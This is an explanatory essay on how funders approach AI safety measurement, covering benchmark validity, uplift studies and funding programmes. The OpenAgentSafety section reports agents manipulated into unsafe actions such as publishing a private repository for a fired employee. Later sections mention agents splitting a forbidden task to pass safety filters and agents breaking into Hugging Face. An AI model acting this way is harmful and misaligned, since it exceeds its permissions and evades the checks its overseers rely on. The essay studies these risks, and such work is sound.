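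To test robustness, the team could train an openly available model on half of its own tasks until the leak rate falls from, say, 20% to 2%, then test the model on tasks that other people wrote in a different format. If the rate on those tasks fell only from 20% to 15%, most of the improvement would be specific to the benchmark.

The foundation also wants applicants to say what they would learn if the project failed. This team could answer that simulated offices would prove a poor guide to real ones if its forecasts did no better than assuming every new agent leaks as often as the last one.

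The rule leaves reviewers a lot of discretion. The call doesn't define "credible", and applicants write their proposals before they have the evidence, so reviewers are judging a plan. Predictive validity is likely to be the hardest part for academics, because the company in this example owns the records of what its agents did, and computing power and model credits don't provide access to them.

Applications closed on 17 May 2026, and the foundation promised to decide that summer. As far as is known, it has not announced any awards, and its programme page lists only the 47 projects from the first two rounds. In June it joined several other funders in a call worth up to $10 million for research on interacting agents. Google DeepMind announced the call in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026).

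### OpenAgentSafety

The best evidence of what the programme's grants have produced so far comes from the first round. In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) studied how often AI agents act unsafely when they have real tools and deal with several people at once. They thank Schmidt Sciences' AI Safety Science programme and DARPA, the US military's research agency, for their support.

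The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand, used a language model to create variations, and checked all 356 resulting tasks themselves. Each agent had a web browser, files, a command line and a chat tool inside a sealed environment with local copies of workplace websites. Other AI models played colleagues and customers, some of whom tried to manipulate the agent. In one task, a fired employee asked the agent to make a private code repository public, and several of the models tested did so.

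The team scored the agents in two ways. A script checked whether the agent had caused a specific harm, such as deleting a protected file. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and could also mark an agent unsafe for attempting a harm it didn't complete. Both rates cover only the tasks in which the agent got far enough to encounter the danger.

| Model | Unsafe according to the AI judge | Unsafe according to the script |
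|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% |

The two methods give very different rankings. OpenAI's o3-mini is the least safe of the seven models according to the judge and the safest according to the scripts, though its lead there is tiny. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 do comparatively well with the judge and worst with the scripts. One likely reason is that more capable agents finish more of what they start, including the harmful parts. The judge is more useful for learning what a model is inclined to do, and the scripts for learning how much damage it did. A single "unsafe" score would have hidden this problem of construct validity.

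The judge also made many mistakes. Two human experts labelled a sample of GPT-4o's runs and agreed with each other 94% of the time. They labelled 71.7% of the runs unsafe, while GPT-4.1, the judge, labelled only 35.9% unsafe. Part of the gap arose because the judge often labelled runs with error messages as ones in which the agent had never reached the danger. Among the runs that each rater counted as reaching the danger, the unsafe share was about 90% for the humans and 62% for the judge. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore treat their published rates as lower bounds. They checked the judge only on GPT-4o's runs, so the ranking of models could change if the judge misses more unsafe runs for some models than for others.

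The most useful result may be that Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of tasks where the user was openly malicious, but in 85.7% of tasks where the user meant no harm and the danger lay in the task's details. A benchmark of only malicious requests would have made the model look much safer than it was.

These rates don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because the researchers designed every task to contain a hazard and didn't compare the results with real use. They also developed the 356 tasks from only 80 originals, so the effective sample is smaller and the standard error of Claude Sonnet 4's rate could be about 7 points instead of 3.4. The models are well behind today's best, so the lasting value of the work is in its tasks and its evidence about graders.

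### BenchCraft and the case for publishing every answer

The BenchCraft project tries to improve benchmarks in general. It appears to be the work that Schmidt Sciences' *Ziang Xiao* describes. Xiao, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, applies the methods of psychological testing to existing benchmarks and builds software to help people design new ones.

Xiao's group has since helped produce *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which pursues the same idea, though it is unconfirmed whether the Schmidt grant paid for it. The paper proposes that anyone who reports a benchmark score should also publish each question, the model's answer and the conditions of the test. To show that this is practical, the researchers assembled OpenEval, a collection of 10.7 million answers from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions.

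With this kind of data, testers can work out how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. If the ten best models miss a question that the ten worst get right, the answer key may well be wrong. Testers can also see when a benchmark is no longer informative. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts, a test of offensive output, could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT, but researchers kept using it widely after 2024.

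Some of these estimates will be rough because some OpenEval datasets cover only 11 models. If about half of those models answer a question correctly, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is around 15 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for a dataset with 252 models. These figures assume the models are independent, but models from the same developer usually aren't, so the actual errors may be larger.

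Analysing answers can show that a benchmark's questions are sound and measure something consistent, but showing that its scores predict results in real use still takes data from that use. Publishing every question also makes it easier for the questions to end up in models' training data. The researchers consider that problem manageable, and less harmful than basing decisions on benchmarks nobody has properly checked.

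## How other funders set priorities, and the case against putting measurement first

Another large funder asked applicants whether their tests measure the right thing before Schmidt Sciences did. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents and made construct validity one of its three main criteria. It was wary of tests set in video games, because nobody knows what a given level of skill at a game implies about an agent's effect on the world, and it preferred tasks from real professions.

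Funders broadly agree that existing tests are poor. They differ on which dangers to test for and how much to spend on testing compared with making AI systems safer.

### Coefficient Giving

Some AI companies have promised to take precautions, such as pausing training, once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. These promises depend on accurate tests. In its 2025 call for proposals, *Capability evaluations are not on track*, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) worried that testing wasn't mature enough to support such promises. It offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better tests, testing methods and access for outside testers.

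Schmidt Sciences had left catastrophic risk out of its 2024 agenda, but Coefficient Giving required new benchmarks to address it. Coefficient Giving wanted to know whether agents could automate AI research, carry out serious cyberattacks or undermine human oversight. It also wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger, meaning that a high score would itself be strong evidence of it. A model that fails an easy hacking test probably can't take down a power grid, but passing doesn't show that it can. Coefficient Giving therefore asked for very hard tasks, which would often take world-class experts days.

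Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, also from 2025, sought technical research on understanding and controlling AI. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, later made a larger grant with a different focus, alignment. In July 2026 the recipient, Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before, announced the commitment of up to $160 million. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of that sum, $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. The other $108 million alone is nearly 11 times what Schmidt Sciences spent on its first round.

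Resolution plans to use AI to speed up theoretical work on alignment. It says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that theory has "more sources of ground truth than empirical metric climbing", presumably because researchers can check a proof line by line, whereas optimizing for a benchmark can make its scores misleading. Resolution would rather depend less on metrics, while Schmidt Sciences wants to improve them. Theory still requires measurement, because a theorem about how a model learns is useful only if its assumptions hold for real models, and someone has to run experiments to find out. Resolution also plans to do small and medium-sized experiments.

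Coefficient Giving still pays for testing. ELLIS Institute's *Coefficient Giving* describes a $1 million grant to Maksym Andriushchenko, whose group works on agent safety and rigorous evaluations.

### The Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. Schmidt Sciences, which joined at the start, said the coalition planned to spend up to $20 million but did not say how much of that Schmidt Sciences would contribute.

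The project mainly funds prevention. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI asks for ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. One of the first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications, went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris for work on rules and incentives for controlling AI. Another went to Stanford researchers who want to make training results more predictable, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

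Testing is still part of the programme. The Alignment Project's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* says benchmarks turn abstract alignment problems into tasks for evaluating solutions. It is unclear how long the programme will last. AISI had promised another round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year.

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, funds formal verification, which Schmidt Sciences declined to support in 2024. In the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (revised May 2026), Nora Ammann observes that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it. She therefore wants people and AI to describe a system mathematically, state what it must never do, and produce a certificate showing that it meets that requirement.

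An AI controller for a power grid might be required to return the grid to a stable state after any disturbance within certain limits. One kind of certificate for this is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, rather like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Finding such a function for a complicated system can be very hard, but checking a proposed one is much easier. An AI can therefore search for the function, and people need to trust only the small program that checks it.

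ARIA and Schmidt Sciences disagree less than this suggests. Schmidt Sciences' doubts were about proofs concerning the largest models themselves, while ARIA mostly wants proofs about what AI produces, such as code and control systems. ARIA's method has a version of the construct validity problem. If the engineers forget to include a type of disturbance, the grid can fail even if the proof is flawless. Ammann recognises this, and part of the programme aims to help people check requirements and assumptions.

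### Two efforts close to the measurement argument

The Hewlett Foundation has given $3.4 million to a University of Virginia team to study predictive validity in biology. AI companies and governments judge biological risk largely by benchmark scores, and the team's leader, Stephen Turner, wants to know how well those scores predict "what a person can actually do with a model".

*Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, from the UVA School of Data Science, describes a research team's plan to recruit about 150 biology students to write or correct laboratory protocols. The team will randomly give the students either a leading AI model or just web search. The company Signature Science will then try the protocols in a laboratory, using harmless organisms and without knowing which group produced them. The team will also test whether it can remove risky knowledge from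 a model without making it less useful.

This is a strong design, but it can reliably detect only large effects. If 30% of the web-search protocols work, about 52% of the AI protocols would have to work for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes groups of equal size and one protocol per student. Testing one model would also show only how much that model helps, so the team would need to test several to learn whether models with higher scores help more.

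In June 2026, Schmidt Sciences joined a multi-agent funding call that applies the measurement argument to a new subject. Its other backers are the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, ARIA and Google.org. The funders worry that agents working for different people could together cause harm that none would cause alone. For example, several agents could split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, each of which passes a safety filter.

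Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* calls test environments "the first major bottleneck", because other research is hard to compare without realistic and reproducible ones. The funders want to know when to trust results from a simulation. They also note that simulating many powerful agents is expensive, while smaller imitations may behave differently. The rest of the agenda covers how groups of agents behave, the infrastructure they use, and how people can oversee them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, grants are for up to $1 million over one to two years.

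| Funder | Programme | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Agent benchmarks, 2023–24 | $25 million granted |
| Open Philanthropy | Technical safety call, 2025 | About $40 million planned |
| Coefficient Giving | Resolution, 2026 | $108 million, plus up to $52 million |
| UK AISI and partners | Alignment Project | More than £27 million awarded |
| ARIA | Safeguarded AI, 2024–27 | £59 million budget |
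| Hewlett Foundation | Virginia biosecurity study | $3.4 million granted |
| Schmidt Sciences and partners | Multi-agent safety call, 2026 | Up to $10 million offered |

The ARIA figure comes from ARIA's *Funded projects*. These sums mix awards, plans and budgets, so they are only a rough guide to priorities, but they suggest that most of the money in the largest programmes goes to work other than testing.

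None of these funders directly attacks Schmidt Sciences' approach. The four objections below are to putting measurement first, and no known published criticism directs them at Feldman.

### Tests don't fix anything

Even a perfect test of whether a chatbot helps poisoners would not make the chatbot less helpful to them. Money spent on tests also can't be spent on safeguards. Tests might even do harm. Before its 2023 call, Open Philanthropy considered whether benchmarks for powerful agents could speed up dangerous AI, presumably by giving developers a target, but decided that the benefits outweighed this risk.

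The best reply is that nobody can tell whether a safeguard works without testing it. Suppose a safeguard halves a model's rate of dangerous answers, from 2% to 1%. In 500 trials of each version, a tester would expect about 10 failures without the safeguard and 5 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the tester would need about 2,300 trials of each version.

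Bad tests can also make gains in general ability look like gains in safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that safety benchmark scores often rise along with general ability. A company could then advertise a smarter model as a safer one.

This reply shows that safety research needs measurement, but not that measurement should come first. If a safeguard cut failures from 50% to 5%, 40 trials with it and 40 without would probably be enough to notice. Crude tests can pick out very large improvements while researchers work on better tests. Precise tests matter more when failures are rare, when improvements are small, or when someone has to decide whether to release a model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the metrology of AI risk alongside work on building trustworthy systems. Working on measurement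 and safeguards at the same time seems more sensible than doing them in a strict order, and Schmidt Sciences has moved in that direction since 2024.

### Grants are slow and models change quickly

Schmidt Sciences' 2026 grants last one to three years, long enough for developers to release several generations of models. Coefficient Giving cites FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, as an example of how quickly scores can rise. Leading models scored less than 2% when the benchmark came out, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 25% by early 2025.

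Rapid AI progress has already led ARIA to cancel a funding round. The round would have paid for a team to develop specialised AI that could use the mathematical tools from its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed and moved £18 million to the tools themselves.

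The usual answer is to fund methods, such as better ways of checking an AI grader, because they should outlast any single benchmark. The ARIA case supports this up to a point, since the tools should become more useful as models get better at using them. But the cancelled work wasn't a benchmark either. Funders probably need to ask whether a project will become more valuable as models improve, and whether companies would do it without a grant. The multi-agent call's selection criteria include the second question.

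Funders can also decide faster. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from its first conversation with Resolution to confirming the grant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest small, rapid grants for urgent studies when a new model shows an unexpected jump in ability.

### Testing a model without its users

Most safety tests study a model by itself or ask people to judge its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT think such tests miss how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do. A chatbot that recites a dangerous fact may add nothing if the fact is easy to find online. Another might give answers that each look harmless but together guide a beginner past every mistake.

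They call this added ability "harmful capability uplift" and measure it with a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

If people with web search complete 20% of a task and people with AI complete 50%, U is 2.5. The researchers also want a third condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether the person contributes anything or just passes on the model's answer. The university's description of the Virginia study doesn't mention an AI-only condition.

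Evidence on uplift is thin. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine comparisons. The reported ratios range from 0.94, meaning people did slightly worse with AI, to 2.5 for planning how to acquire bioweapons with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Three of the nine comparisons had 8 to 25 people per group, several had no reported sample size, and only one had released data.

The ratio is also unreliable in small studies. When nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, U is infinite, which the researchers treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. But suppose each group has eight people and everyone has a 10% chance of success, with or without AI. There is about a one-in-four chance that all eight unaided people fail and at least one aided person succeeds. The study would then report infinite uplift from a model that didn't help at all. Larger groups would make this much less likely,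 and Vaccaro and colleagues do ask for studies with a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to worry about.

A harder problem is that researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use a harmless substitute and show that it predicts performance on the dangerous task. In the main text, Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a substitute that explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. In their appendix, they suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variation. A correlation that low seems far too weak a basis for deciding whether to release a model.

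Studies with people also take months, which makes the speed problem worse. The researchers' solution is to estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier studies:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in uplift when that score rises by one point. Testers would then run a full study only as a spot check or when the forecast crossed a threshold. This could save a lot of time, but nine comparisons using different tasks are far too few to fit the formula well. The newest models, for which the forecast matters most, also tend to score higher than any in the earlier data, so the formula would have to extrapolate.

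Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues make a broader version of the objection in *Reality Check* (2025). They argue that testing has concentrated on a system's immediate outputs rather than its later effects on people's behaviour, work and institutions. A hospital model might give good advice in every test and still cause harm if doctors gradually stop checking it.

Defenders of measurement can accept nearly all of this objection, because it is an argument for measuring more. The claim "This model is safe for the public" is about people as well as the model, so a test of it must include people somewhere to have construct validity. Tests of the model alone also become more realistic when agents act with little human involvement. But the objection counts against a programme that spends nearly all its money on the technical side. Whether doctors keep checking the model's advice depends partly on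 their workload and the hospital's rules, and researchers can't learn about those by studying the model.

### Dependence on AI companies

Researchers who study the most advanced models usually need the developers' permission or help. Coefficient Giving says outside evaluators already have limited access and expects tighter security to reduce that access further. Developers also control some of the evidence. OpenAI itself ran the FrontierMath test of o3, and Coefficient Giving notes that the company had access to the benchmark.

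Companies provide money too. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft also back it. Google DeepMind and Google.org are among the funders of the multi-agent call, whose terms let each funder add "limitations or guidance" to the awards it pays for. Schmidt Sciences has its own connection to Google, which Eric Schmidt used to run and whose models some grantees may test.

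Even donors who don't work for AI companies may depend on those companies' success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some of the field's main individual donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI. A crash in AI valuations could therefore cut the budgets of the people who investigate AI companies.

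These are reasons for concern, but they don't show that anyone has changed a result to please a company. OpenAI supplied model access for Schmidt Sciences' first round, yet OpenAgentSafety reported high rates of unsafe behaviour in several OpenAI models. This is only moderately reassuring, because the models were commercially available, so OpenAI could not easily have kept researchers from using them. An unfavourable study that needed special access would be stronger evidence.

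OpenAI also has a selfish reason to want independent research. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that today's main methods may not scale as expected, in which case "uncorrelated work" by outsiders becomes especially important. Researchers who agreed with the company would be less useful in that case.

Funders can reduce researchers' dependence on developers by paying for work on models whose weights anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for such work, including research on measuring and forecasting risk. The credits still come from a developer, but a researcher who has downloaded the weights can keep testing the model after publishing something the developer dislikes. Results from open models may not apply to the strongest closed ones, so some of the most important tests will still need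 a company's cooperation.
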